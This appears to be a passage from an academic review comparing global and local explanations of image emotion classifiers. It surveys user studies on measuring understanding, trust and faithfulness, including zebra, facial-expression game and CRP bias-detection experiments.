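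Together, these experiments suggest that many cues feed into something close to a single feature near the output. That feature explains little, because users learn nothing new from being told that the model "detected sadness" before answering "sad". The useful information is in the earlier cues, which differ from picture to picture.

### Do abstract categories need global explanations?

The variety of cues suggests an argument for explaining emotion classifiers globally:

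1. The pictures in an abstract category share no visible part.
2. A local explanation shows only the cues in one picture.
3. A few local explanations therefore can't show the rule by which the classifier assigns the label.
4. People need to know that rule to understand the classifier.
5. Abstract categories therefore need global explanations.

The claim about shared parts is true of the category, but the argument depends on it being true of the classifier, which it may not be. A crude network might label every dark blue picture "sad", although sadness has nothing to do with dark blue. Two or three altered images would expose that rule. Conversely, pictures of zebras need not share a visible part either, and a zebra classifier may rely on legs in one picture and a mane in another. The number of separate cues the classifier uses therefore matters more than how abstract the label is. Abstract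 labels make it more likely that the classifier uses many cues, as Ding and colleagues' icons suggest.

By definition, a local explanation covers one picture, though some methods provide a little more. Concept images show what else activates the same filter, and a counterfactual image shows how the classifier responds to a second, slightly different picture. Neither shows which other cues would have led to the same label.

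The number of local explanations a person needs depends partly on how many reasons the classifier has for a label and how common each reason is. If a classifier has two equally common reasons for the label "sad", and each local explanation correctly identifies the reason in its picture, five randomly chosen pictures will include both reasons 94 percent of the time, so a few local explanations are usually enough. With twenty equally common reasons, a person would have to look at about 72 pictures on average to see them all. If a reason accounts for only 2 percent of the pictures, there is a 67 percent chance that twenty random pictures won't include it. Choosing the pictures carefully reduces these numbers, but requires knowing how the pictures should differ.

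Even a complete collection of reasons would not be a rule for predicting labels, because pictures labelled "awe" may have skies as dark as those labelled "sad". A person also needs to know when a dark sky is not enough to determine the label. This problem exists for concrete labels too, but it is probably greater for emotions, where one cue can count towards several labels.

Whether people need the rule depends on what they want to do. Someone who objects to the label on one photograph needs to know what caused that label, and a summary of thousands of other photographs may be irrelevant. Someone deciding whether to use the classifier at all needs the summary more than the cause of any one label. The argument therefore supports global explanations for general questions about a classifier but gives no reason to abandon local ones. It also doesn't show that the summary is good, since an average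 over dissimilar pictures may not describe any of them.

A more serious objection is that there may be no short rule that describes how the classifier assigns a label. The trained weights determine the label for every possible picture, but a reader can't make sense of millions of weights, and a short description may not match them closely. Vasu and colleagues' lists of rules covered only about half of new pictures of scenes, and Canizales and colleagues found hundreds of sufficient sets of concepts for a single picture of a car. If "sad" is at least as varied as "kitchen" or "car", a short explanation will be wrong about many pictures, and an accurate one may be too long to read.

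Some psychologists also think that emotions themselves follow no fixed rule. InternetUA describes a debate between two camps. One holds that emotions are built into the brain and have universal facial expressions. The other, the constructionists, who include Barrett, holds that the brain constructs each emotion for the situation from context and past experience. Barrett and colleagues reviewed machine-learning studies from both camps and concluded that the models had only reproduced the assumptions and examples researchers had put into them. Angkasirisan (2024) is more hopeful, arguing in *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding* that networks trained on a combination of reported feelings, context, bodily signals and behaviour could help show whether emotion categories are innate or learned.

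The two positions may be compatible, because a network trained on such varied data would depend less on a prepared list of labels. But a classifier trained on EmoSet must choose one of eight emotions for every picture, so its success can't show that there are eight kinds of emotion. A global explanation of this classifier could reveal that it associates sadness with dim light and solitary figures. This finding would be about the network and the people who chose and labelled its training pictures, and it would hold even if no rule defined sadness itself.

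A global explanation can still be useful when no short, complete rule exists, provided it includes the share of pictures it covers. Suppose six rules account for 70 percent of the pictures that a classifier labels "sad". A user who knows this figure can rely on the rules for a general impression and knows that the other 30 percent need individual explanations.

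## What it means to understand a classifier and how this is measured

A person who has read six rules for the label "sad" may say they understand the classifier. Researchers check this by asking the person to use what they learned, for example to predict the label of a new photograph. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats understanding as something people demonstrate through abilities. Two such abilities are predicting the classifier's labels and naming the rule behind them. A person can have one without the other, so the result of an experiment depends on which ability it tests.

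### Understanding, trust and satisfaction

Many experiments on explanations measure trust, reliance or satisfaction instead of understanding. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024) surveys these experiments and lists separate measures for all four. Trust is an attitude, such as the belief that the classifier's labels are usually right. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting the classifier's suggested label. Satisfaction is a judgement that the system or its explanation is clear, useful or pleasant. A person can trust the classifier, rely on it and be satisfied with it without knowing how it works.

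Understanding a classifier better can reduce a person's trust in it. Someone who learns that a classifier labels every dark blue picture "sad", for example, has good reason to trust it less. Some researchers therefore measure whether trust is appropriate instead of whether it is high. They count how often people accept a wrong label (over-reliance) and reject a correct one (under-reliance). For evoked emotion, they would first have to decide whose feelings determine which label is correct.

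The feeling of understanding a classifier is also different from understanding it. A typical questionnaire asks people how much they agree with the statement "I understand how the classifier decides". Ma notes that their answers don't always match their performance, because people sometimes overestimate their understanding of a model.

*Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that people can give similar ratings of their own understanding but differ greatly in how well they choose between classifiers. In its experiment, 60 people who had never taken part in research on explainable AI saw explanations of three object classifiers. They rated how well they understood the explanations on a seven-point scale and chose the classifier they expected to be most accurate. At the start, the 15 people who saw LIME explanations gave an average rating of 4.3, and the 15 who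 saw Grad-CAM maps gave 4.0. But the LIME group chose the right classifier only 36 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the Grad-CAM group. With such small groups, the difference in ratings means little.

### Questions that test understanding

The table gives a sample question for each of the main measures, using the playground photograph where possible.

| Measure | Sample question | Explanations it suits |
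|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | "Which of the eight labels will the classifier give this new photograph?" | Local or global, depending on the design |
| Predicting the effect of a change | "If the sky were brighter, would the label still be 'sad'?" | Mainly local |
| Naming the features used | "Did the sky, the swings or the bench count most towards 'sad'?" | Local for one picture, global for a whole label |
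| Detecting a planted bias | "Which irrelevant property does this classifier rely on?" | Mainly global |
| Choosing the better model | "Which of these three classifiers will make the fewest mistakes on new pictures?" | Mainly global |
| Labelling concepts | "What do these nine snippets have in common?" | Global explanations stated in concepts |
| Rating scale | "From 1 to 5, how easy is this explanation to understand?" | Either, but it measures opinion |

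Ma found that forward simulation was the most common way of testing understanding. In one version, the participant predicts the hidden label while seeing a local explanation of the test picture, such as a saliency map. This tests whether people can interpret that explanation. In the other, participants see explanations only beforehand and must apply what they learned to a picture shown without one. That version suits global explanations. Showing the map during the test can also reveal the answer. In *Understanding the Role of Explanations in Computer Vision Applications*, Alqaraawi (2022) points out that some saliency maps directly reflect the network's score, so a participant could read the score from the map without knowing the reasons for it.

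Alqaraawi's tasks also included selecting the part of an object that mattered and choosing a part to cover. These tasks are harder to set for "sad", because a cue such as dusk affects the whole scene and can't be covered like part of an object. It works better to edit a copy of the photograph, for example by brightening the sky, and ask participants to predict the classifier's new label. Researchers can then run the classifier on the copy to get the correct answer. Questions about which features the classifier used are harder to score, because the correct answer usually comes from another explanation method, which may itself be unfaithful.

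Researchers can avoid this difficulty by planting a bias. They train a classifier on pictures in which an irrelevant property accompanies a label, so they know in advance what participants should find. Schüßler used an artificial dataset called Two4Two for this purpose in *User-Centred Evaluations in Computer Vision*. For an emotion classifier, researchers could add a thin white border to most of the training pictures labelled "sad". The border would be easy to notice on a saliency map, unlike a bias towards labelling women "sad".

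To test whether people can choose the better model, Zhang and colleagues used three classifiers with accuracies of 84.1, 71.6 and 56.5 percent on ImageNet. Participants saw five pictures to which all three classifiers had given the same label, so they could compare the classifiers only by their explanations. The researchers picked pictures for which the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable-looking explanations. This gave participants a fair chance of success, but someone could also succeed by always choosing the map that best covered the animal. The task therefore measures whether people read explanations as the researchers intended, and Zhang and colleagues say they were testing participants' comprehension rather than the explanations themselves.

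Labelling concepts has a similar weakness. If everyone writes "dark" under concept images of a night street and a winter field, they agree on what the images suggest, but the filter may be responding to emptiness instead. A follow-up question about a bright, empty car park and a dark, crowded cinema would distinguish darkness from emptiness.

### What the explanation adds

A high score in forward simulation does not show that the explanation helped, because people may predict many labels without it. The usual remedy is a comparison group:

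gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If people who saw explanations correctly predict 75 percent of the classifier's labels and people who did not see them predict 68 percent, the gain is seven percentage points. Both groups should see the same example pictures with the classifier's labels, since people can learn a lot from examples alone. Schüßler argues that simple example-based explanations should be the benchmark for every new method.

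Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) set out a training-then-test design for images in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. As Baer and colleagues describe it, participants first studied saliency maps together with the model's output, then used the explanations to predict its output for new pictures. The training phase matters because a saliency map has no obvious meaning to someone who has never seen how the highlighted areas relate to the labels.

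When the categories are emotions, participants can also predict a classifier's labels by reporting their own feelings. Suppose a classifier labels pictures "sad" or "not sad" and agrees with ordinary viewers on 70 of 100 pictures. Ana, who shares the ordinary viewers' feelings and has seen no explanation, answers with what she feels and scores 70. Ben and Clara have learned from an explanation that the classifier relies on dim light. Both use this to predict its label correctly on 15 of the 30 pictures where it disagrees with viewers, but Ben also applies the rule too often and gets 15 of the other 70 wrong.

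| Participant | Correct on 70 agreements | Correct on 30 disagreements | Total | Average of the two percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 70 | 50% |
| Ben | 55 (79%) | 15 (50%) | 70 | 64% |
| Clara | 65 (93%) | 15 (50%) | 80 | 71% |

Ben scores 21 percentage points lower than Ana on the agreements and 50 points higher on the disagreements. Their total scores are equal because there are more than twice as many agreements as disagreements, so the total alone would make the explanation appear useless even though Ben learned something from it.

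The total can also rise when nobody has learned anything about the classifier. Suppose Dan carelessly overlooks the tears in ten of the agreed pictures at first and scores 60. A saliency map then draws his attention to the tears, which helps him notice what viewers feel, and he scores 70. His ten-point gain equals Clara's lead over Ana, but he still gets none of the 30 disagreements right.

The score on disagreements is not enough by itself either. Someone who always gives the opposite of their own feeling would get all 30 disagreements right and all 70 agreements wrong. Their two percentages would average 50, the same as Ana's. The average rises above 50 only if a person can tell to some extent when the classifier will differ from the ordinary response.

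A short test makes the problem worse. Twenty randomly chosen pictures would include only about six disagreements, so each would change that part of the score by about 17 percentage points. It is better to choose ten agreements and ten disagreements. The researchers should also ask participants how each picture makes them feel before mentioning the classifier. A person who finds empty playgrounds peaceful disagrees with the classifier about different pictures than Ana does, and the annotators' labels wouldn't reveal this.

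### How much does faithfulness help?

Researchers often judge explanations by faithfulness alone, assuming that more faithful explanations produce more understanding. Baer and colleagues, who call faithfulness "correctness", tested this assumption with 200 participants. They used artificial curves instead of pictures so that people couldn't rely on everyday knowledge. Each curve went up and down at random over 200 points, with a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) added to a stretch of 30 points. The random part had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added one was hard to spot.

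The researchers presented the classes as the decisions of an AI, but there was no trained model, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation would show. A heatmap over the curve highlighted the important stretch but did not show whether it contained a peak or a valley. The highlight was in the right place for a quarter of the participants, and the researchers shifted it for the others so that it covered only 85, 70 or 55 percent of the stretch. Everyone predicted the class of 20 curves with feedback and then of 20 more without it, then described the pattern they thought the AI used.

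| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy in the test | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50 percent. Participants' accuracy was clearly lower at 70 and 55 percent heatmap correctness than at 100 percent, but the comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive. The averages don't show how much individual participants differed. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, while many others stayed near chance. At 70 and 55 percent, nobody predicted more than 15 correctly.

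Baer and colleagues interpret the results as showing a threshold somewhere between 70 and 100 percent, below which further errors make little difference. This may be true, but people's accuracy at the 70 percent level was already so close to guessing that a steady decline that stops at chance would look much the same. The study also had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show how much the explanations helped, or whether the shifted heatmaps misled people or merely failed to help.

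Self-ratings fell much less than performance. In the group with correct heatmaps, 59 percent of participants said they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40 percent in the group with 70 percent correctness and 37 percent in the group with 55 percent correctness. Ratings were related to accuracy only in the group with correct heatmaps, and mainly among participants who predicted well.

The percentages do not carry over to saliency maps of photographs. For example, Grad-CAM's rank correlation with the effect of covering patches is on a different scale and cannot be converted to these percentages. Shifting a highlighted stretch of a curve also has no clear counterpart when the classifier relies on the light in the whole picture. Viewers also have strong intuitions about photographs, and the curves were designed to exclude such intuitions. With emotional pictures, a poor explanation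 might barely lower the total score because people would fall back on their own feelings, and their predictions would suffer mainly on pictures where the classifier disagrees with them. According to Baer and colleagues, Colin and colleagues found no clear link across several image tasks between how faithful an explanation is and how well it helps people predict the classifier, although the maps they compared also differed in appearance and complexity.

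Two findings are likely to apply to images as well. A completely faithful explanation can still leave many people unable to predict the model's output, because they have to work out the model's rule from the explanation. A questionnaire also can't replace a test, because people who learned nothing may still feel that they understand.

### Replacing participants with software

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers give the same task to a language model. The model reads examples and explanations, then predicts the classifier's labels for new inputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on text classifiers, including one that sorts comments by emotion. The paper compared three types of explanation (concepts, word scores and written reasons) with matching conditions that had no explanation. In every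 test set, the classifier had labelled half of the texts correctly and half incorrectly.

With this balance, a language model that always gives the correct answer should agree with the classifier 50 percent of the time, just as Ana's average is 50. But when the class names were visible, the language models agreed with the classifier more than 70 percent of the time on several datasets, without seeing any examples or explanations. To reach 70 percent, they had to reproduce at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes. The same texts probably misled both the language models and the classifier. Human participants could be misled in the same way, so even a good score on disagreements needs a comparison group.

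Explanations added little to these scores for three of the four language models; Llama-3.1-8B was the exception. The content of the explanation sometimes seemed not to matter. In a task about dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another used "Scholarship" and "Professor", yet both led to an average score of 71.2 percent. Poché and colleagues suspect that the language models mostly solved the original task and made little use of information about the classifier, but note that their results do not prove the explanations went unused.

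One possible remedy is to hide the class names, so that "dentist" becomes "Class_1" and the language model has to learn what each class means. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates a new problem. They tested an explanation that only named the predicted class. It contained no information about how the classifier decides, but it scored higher than every real method because it revealed what "Class_1" stood for. An explanation that gave a synonym instead of the name could have the same effect.

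The experiment covered only text and language models with up to 15 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. A model that processes images could take the same shortcut, seeing a funeral and answering "sad" without using the explanation. Renaming "sad" to "Class_3" would not hide the label if the explanation mentioned tears and gravestones. It is somewhat encouraging that explanations helped most on the emotion dataset, where labels such as anger and annoyance are easy to confuse. Poché and colleagues recommend difficult tasks and extra cases in which the classifier is wrong. For an emotion classifier, this would mean more pictures where its answer differs from the ordinary response.

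*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, by Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, presents PASTA, which automates ratings instead of predictions. Twenty-four people rated explanations of image classifiers. The explanations came from 20 methods and covered 1,000 images. Raters answered six questions, including whether the explanation matched how they would explain the label, whether they could trust it, and whether it was easy to understand, which produced about 633,000 ratings. PASTA uses these ratings to train a small network that predicts them from the output of an existing vision-language model such as CLIP.

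The automated ratings agree only moderately with human ratings. The best automated version had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the most common human rating of whether an explanation matched the rater's own, compared with 0.84 for an individual rater. For ease of understanding, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.72. The automated score is therefore a poor guide to whether people find an explanation easy to understand. Even if it matched human ratings perfectly, it would measure only people's opinions of the explanations.

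Kazmierczak and colleagues also used the score to adjust saliency maps. When they optimised a map for the score alone, it highlighted invented areas and left out others. For a picture labelled "home or hotel", the predicted rating rose from 4.13 to 4.32 out of 5, while a measure of faithfulness fell from 0.098 to 0.033. For one labelled "Renaissance", faithfulness hardly changed. They warn that optimising only for human preference ignores what the model does. The danger is probably greater with emotion classifiers, because raters expect the face to be highlighted and would rate such a map highly even if the classifier had relied on the background.

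### Does successful prediction prove understanding?

Forward simulation assumes that a person who can predict a classifier's answers understands the classifier. This is often reasonable, since someone with no idea how it works would have trouble predicting its unusual answers. But people can also predict well for reasons other than understanding.

A participant can do well on a prediction test by luck. With two labels and 20 test pictures, a person who guesses will get at least 14 right about 6 percent of the time, so a group of 50 guessers will include about three who seem to have learned something. Longer tests reduce this problem, but they help less when a participant has a wrong rule that happens to work. Suppose the playground classifier relies on dim light, but a participant believes that it looks for the absence of people. If the two go together in 90 percent of the test pictures,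 the participant will predict about 90 percent of the labels correctly, however long the test is. Pictures that separate the two cues, such as a dark, crowded street and a bright, empty beach, would expose the wrong rule. Some participants in Baer and colleagues' study may have relied on a wrong rule of this kind. Of the 23 who did well with correct heatmaps, 12 named the right pattern, nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some of the nine may have known the right pattern but been unable to put it into words.

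Prior knowledge can also lead to correct predictions. Ana predicted 70 labels correctly without knowing anything about the classifier, and the language models did well on texts for a similar reason. A comparison group and separate scores for disagreements correct for most of this effect, provided that the test includes enough disagreements.

Forward simulation can also make the opposite mistake and miss understanding that people can partly express in words. With 85 percent correct heatmaps, 17 people named the right pattern, but nine of them correctly predicted fewer than 16 of the 20 curves. Their heatmaps were slightly out of place, which may have made the rule hard to apply. Asking for both a prediction and a description is therefore better than relying on either alone.

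Rare failures are the hardest to detect by asking people to predict a classifier's labels. Suppose a classifier labels every picture with a white border "sad", whatever it shows, and one picture in 100 has such a border. A person who knows everything about the classifier except this will predict about 99 percent of its labels correctly. A test of 20 randomly chosen pictures has an 82 percent chance of including no bordered picture, and a test would need about 300 pictures to have a 95 percent chance of including one. Knowing about the border could still matter more than knowing everything else about the classifier, for example if a newspaper used it on an archive in which every photograph has a border. Asking participants directly about faults would test for this knowledge without hundreds of predictions, but they can answer only if the explanations they saw included some bordered pictures.

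## Experiments that compare global and local explanations

Researchers would need four groups of people to measure how much each kind of explanation helps by itself and how much it adds to the other: one with no explanation, one with only local explanations, one with only global explanations and one with both. None of the four experiments described here includes all of these groups, and only one of the experiments involves emotion.

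### Predicting a zebra classifier

Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, came closest to this design. They first developed a method that puts local and global explanations on the same scale. It combines TCAV with Integrated Gradients, a technique for making saliency maps. Like Visual-TCAV, Integrated Gradients adds up gradients in small steps from a baseline, such as a blank white image. They apply this technique to the activations in one layer and count only the change that lies along a concept's vector. Their score, Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS), estimates how much the concept raised or lowered the label's probability for one picture.

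The calculation is simplest when the baseline is the picture itself with some of the concept taken out. Let a be the picture's activations, v the concept activation vector, λ the amount of the concept to remove, and p the probability that the classifier gives to the label:

ICS = p(a) − p(a − λv)

The classifier gives the playground picture a 62 percent probability of being "sad". If removing dim light from the picture's activations lowers this to 40 percent, dim light has a score of 0.22, which is the local explanation. The global explanation is the average score over all the "sad" pictures. If that average is 0.12, dim light mattered more for the playground than for the average sad picture. TCAV's global score doesn't allow this comparison because it uses only the signs of the local scores, not their sizes.

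Schrouff and colleagues also compared the two scores on a network trained to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in images whose colours were irrelevant to the task. The TCAV scores for colour were significant in two of the network's three layers, but the ICS scores for colour were close to zero.

For the user study, the researchers recruited 78 people who worked in machine learning and showed them 40 pictures from the internet. Participants said whether they would label each picture "zebra" and whether they expected the classifier, a network trained on ImageNet, to do so. Many of the pictures were borderline cases, such as a cross between a zebra and a donkey. Everyone received basic information about the classifier, including a few training pictures and its success rate of 92 percent in recognising zebras in a sample from ImageNet.

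One group received nothing else. Another also saw a global explanation beside every question, with a chart of ICS scores for six concepts and a short written interpretation. According to the interpretation, the classifier relied mostly on the presence of an animal and on stripes, somewhat on a grassy background, and hardly at all on colour. The last group saw the same global explanation and a local one, a chart of the six scores for the individual picture.

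The table shows how often each group correctly predicted the classifier's answer. A picture counted as having a clear human label if at least 80 percent of all participants agreed on the label.

| Group | People | All 40 pictures | Classifier matched the human label (19 pictures) | Classifier contradicted the human label (11) | No clear human label (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 27 | 69% | 66% | 68% | 65% |
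| Global | 28 | 65% | 66% | 68% | 58% |
| Global and local | 23 | 82% | 84% | 74% | 72% |

Adding local explanations to the global one raised accuracy by 17 percentage points. It also made participants agree more with one another about the classifier's answers. Their Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.60, compared with 0.28 in the group given only the global explanation and 0.35 in the group given no explanations.

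The global explanation alone did not help. Schrouff and colleagues say it might have hurt slightly, but the evidence for harm is weak. They did not correct for multiple comparisons, and the published percentages are slightly inconsistent. In the group without explanations, the overall 69 percent is higher than each of the three figures it should be the average of. Recalculating the totals from those figures gives about 66 percent with no explanation, 65 with the global one and 78 with both. The benefit of adding local explanations is still large, but the global explanation alone lowers the total by only about one percentage point.

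The group without explanations scored about the same whether the classifier matched the human label or contradicted it, so participants were not simply repeating their own labels the way Ana did with her feelings about sad pictures. Local explanations helped mainly when the classifier matched the human label, where the local group scored 18 points higher than the global group. When the classifier contradicted the label, the difference was only 6 points and not statistically significant, though there were only 11 such pictures.

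The local explanations may also have revealed part of the answer. ICS scores come from the classifier's output for the same picture that participants had to judge, and the instructions explained that positive scores made "zebra" more likely and negative scores less likely. For the cross between a zebra and a donkey, all six scores were about zero, and the classifier's answer was "not zebra". A participant could get this right by reading the chart, without learning anything that would help with the next picture. However, some participants were unsure whether scores of zero meant "not zebra", since the classifier might be using a concept that wasn't on the list.

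Because no group saw only local explanations, we can't tell whether the global explanation contributed to the 82 percent. Some participants who saw both said they gave more weight to a local score when the concept was important globally, so a positive score for "animal" counted for more than a negative score for "colour". This is a sensible way to combine the two, but nobody measured whether it improved their predictions.

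Schrouff and colleagues suggest that their test did not suit global explanations because people had to answer questions about individual pictures, many of them unusual. A simpler reason may be that the global explanation told people little they didn't already believe, since most people would guess that a zebra classifier relies on animals and stripes. It also left out how many stripes were enough, which people needed to know for borderline cases. A global explanation of an emotion classifier could be more surprising. For example, a person who learns that dim light counts more than facial expressions has a reason to change many predictions.

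### A game that responds to facial expressions

The experiment closest to emotion classifiers is a study of a facial expression recogniser, which classifies expressed emotion. In *I think you need help! Here's why* (Nahulanthran, Vered and colleagues, 2024), 20 people played a computer game in front of a camera. Players moved a dot across a grid towards a goal while avoiding obstacles and three randomly moving enemies. If the recogniser detected mostly anger, fear, sadness, disgust or surprise over two seconds, the game offered a hint that revealed the enemies' next moves and recommended a move.

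The recogniser uses a trained model to detect facial action units, then applies fixed rules to convert these into one of six emotions, or "neutral" if no emotion reaches 50 percent confidence. An explanation stated in action units therefore uses the same features as the rules that choose the emotion, which makes it more likely to be faithful than a saliency map of EmoNet. But it doesn't explain how the trained model detects an action unit, such as a wrinkled nose, from the pixels.

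Ten players received explanations and ten did not. The global explanation was a five-minute video, shown once before the game. It described which emotions triggered hints, how long to hold an expression and which action units mattered for each emotion. Players could see the local explanation during the game by pressing a button. It showed the predicted emotion, the camera frames used for the prediction and the action units detected in them, such as parted lips or a raised eyebrow. The other ten players knew only that the camera detected emotions and that these triggered the hints.

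Everyone then played a second game with the keyboard disabled, in which the dot moved only when the player made an expression that would have triggered a hint. This reverses forward simulation, because players knew which output they wanted and had to create an input that would produce it.

| Average result | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Hints triggered per game | 2.76 | 0.66 |
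| Collisions with enemies per game | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| Score in the second game | 53.8 | 26.7 |

All three differences were statistically significant, but the evidence for the first two is weaker than it looks. Each person played the first game nine times, and the published test statistics are far too large for a comparison of ten people with ten. The researchers seem to have treated every game as a separate observation, which overstates the certainty because one person's games tend to resemble each other. The result for the second game doesn't have this problem. Explanations didn't improve the overall score in the first game, probably because avoiding enemies took extra moves, which used fuel.

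In interviews, all ten players with explanations correctly said that mainly negative emotions triggered hints. Nine of the ten without explanations were at least partly wrong, for example believing that a thoughtful or confused face would trigger one. Players with explanations also reported trusting the system more, and they accepted more of its hints.

This design can't separate the effects of global and local explanations, because the same ten people received both. Nahulanthran and colleagues report that players accepted more hints when they had opened the local explanation, but players chose when to open it. Players already interested in the hints may have pressed the button more often. Randomly assigning some players to the video and others to the button would have avoided this problem.

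The video also included the rule that anger triggers a hint, which is about the game rather than the recogniser. A player who knew only this rule could scowl at the camera and do well in both games. The control group did not have this information, so part of the difference between the groups may come from knowing the game's rules. A fairer control group would have watched a video that listed the emotions that triggered hints but left out the action units.

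Even with a better control group, the results would apply only partly to a classifier that labels photographs. Players could try an expression, see the result and try another, whereas someone looking at a labelled photograph gets no such feedback. Action units also give players specific facial movements to make, but there is no comparable instruction for the playground, whose label may depend on light and emptiness.

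### Concept images and saliency maps

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) shows concept images next to the map for each filter. Its developers tested whether it helps people detect a planted bias. They trained two versions of an object classifier, one of which learned to rely on a thick black border around the picture. Participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw a picture with a border and an explanation of the classifier's decision, then said whether the border had influenced the decision.

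Each participant saw explanations from one of five methods, with 25 people per method. Besides CRP, these were Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, SHAP, and the older technique on which CRP builds. SHAP divides the score among parts of the picture by a rule from game theory. When the border had influenced the classifier, people shown CRP explanations said so 89.1 percent of the time. When it hadn't, they correctly said no 72.6 percent of the time. The figures for Grad-CAM, the next best method, were 74.9 and 52.6 percent. People shown Integrated Gradients scored 53.7 and 49.7 percent, hardly better than guessing.

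The Integrated Gradients group was nevertheless the most confident, at about 77 percent, just ahead of the CRP group at 76 percent. The Integrated Gradients group also rated its maps among the clearest. CRP helped participants most but received the lowest clarity ratings.

CRP's advantage may come from the concept images, but the experiment doesn't prove this, because people with CRP also saw separate maps for different filters, while the other groups saw a single map. Testing one group with only the separate maps and another with only the concept images would have shown how much the images added and whether people needed the maps. All participants also knew to look for a border, and an unknown or less visible bias would probably be harder to find.

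The question in this experiment was about individual decisions, as in the zebra study, but here information about other pictures probably helped. This may be because CRP linked that information to particular places in the picture. The global explanation of the zebra classifier described an average over many pictures, so participants had to work out how it applied to a particular one. Nobody has tested this idea by comparing the two formats on the same classifier.

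### Ratings of local and global charts

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed global and local explanations to the same 128 people. Each participant saw seven explanations of different models, once without and once with a text written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a multimodal language model. Four were local, including a saliency map of a faulty circuit board and a chart of the factors behind one patient's risk of death. The other three were global charts about credit risk, bicycle rentals and manufacturing quality.

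The study measured perceived understanding by asking people to rate the statement "I understand how the model works" from 1 to 5. The average rating rose from 3.61 without the text to 3.96 with it. Trust in the predictions rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Understanding ratings rose by 0.36 points for local explanations and 0.32 for global ones. This difference was not statistically significant, but as Truss and colleagues point out, that doesn't establish that the text helps equally with both.

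More importantly, the comparison measures how much the text added to each kind of explanation, so it can't show which kind people understand better. The ratings of the explanations themselves can't show this either, because each explanation came with a different task. A global chart about manufacturing quality had the lowest average rating, 3.32, but the circuit board's local map, at 3.63, scored below the other two global charts. All three global charts summarised models that work with tables of data, so the study included no global explanation of an image classifier. Its only image was the circuit board.

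Perceived understanding rose most for the circuit board, by 0.53 points, which suggests that people welcome help with saliency maps. It is unclear whether they understood the model any better. The text explained what the colours meant, but it also mentioned that such maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 percent in an earlier study, which is a reason to trust the system but does not explain how the model decides.

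Nearly all of the increase in trust was associated with the increase in perceived understanding. Truss and colleagues accept that people may have understood more, or that a plausible text may only have made them think they did. The second possibility is serious because the Integrated Gradients group in the CRP study was confident while mostly guessing.

### Why global explanations help in some studies

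Results also conflict outside image classification. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews 37 studies of people who used AI systems to analyse data or make decisions. In some studies, global explanations helped people understand the model and kept them from trusting it too much, but in others they added to people's workload without improving their performance.

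Ziadeh and Knoche propose that the benefit depends on whether users can check a prediction against the input. Someone who looks at a table of data about a defendant can't easily see why a model predicts another crime, so it helps to know how much weight the model generally gives to each column. When the input is a text or a picture, people can read or look at it and form their own opinion. A doctor who sees a circle around a suspected tumour, for example, can examine that part of the scan and may find a summary of the model's general behaviour unnecessary.

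The idea is plausible, but it rests on very little evidence. Ziadeh and Knoche cite two studies in favour of global explanations and two against. They cite one of these, by Wang and Yin (2021), both as evidence of a benefit and as evidence of no effect. That study included two tasks, so both citations could be correct, but Ziadeh and Knoche don't say which result came from which task. They also describe both studies that found no benefit as using material that people could check for themselves, but their table lists only one, on moderating online content, as using such material, and the other as using numerical data. The contrast between tabular data and readable inputs therefore depends largely on a single study.

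Elsewhere, the survey also favours global explanations, recommending them for tasks with text, images or video so that users know what the system can find and what it is likely to miss. The reason given is that searching through such material is tiring, and tired people may look only at what the system has highlighted. Being able to check a prediction would then help them little, because they may have stopped checking.

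The proposed reason doesn't account for the global explanation's failure to help in the zebra study, even though participants could judge for themselves whether an animal was a zebra. They had to predict the classifier's answer, which they couldn't learn by looking at the animal. Without an explanation, they were wrong about roughly a third of the pictures.

Emotion fits neither of the survey's categories well. A viewer can see what the playground photograph shows, as with a photograph of a zebra, and can tell at once whether it seems sad. But this only checks the label against one person's feelings and doesn't show how the classifier chose it. As with the model that predicts crime from a table, the user can see the input but not how the model weighs it. With expressed emotion, even the label can be hard to check, since a close-up of the tearful bride doesn't show that she is happy.

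Checking labels by eye is also impractical for an archivist who uses the classifier to sort 10,000 photographs. If a global explanation shows that dim light raises the score for "sad", the archivist can check the evening pictures first, and may find a lantern-lit wedding mislabeled "sad".

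## Experiments on explanations of facial emotion classifiers

Emotion labels are easiest to explain in pictures of faces, because psychologists have already named the movements that make up an expression. Paul Ekman's Facial Action Coding System divides these movements into action units, and *A Deep Learning Perspective on the Origin of Facial Expressions* (2017) notes that a list of the active units and their intensities can describe any expression. A surprised face, for example, typically combines raised inner and outer brows, raised upper eyelids and a dropped jaw. Anyone can check an explanation such as "inner brow raised" against the photograph. No such system exists for sad landscapes, and two people may agree that a playground looks desolate when one means the light and the other means the empty swings.

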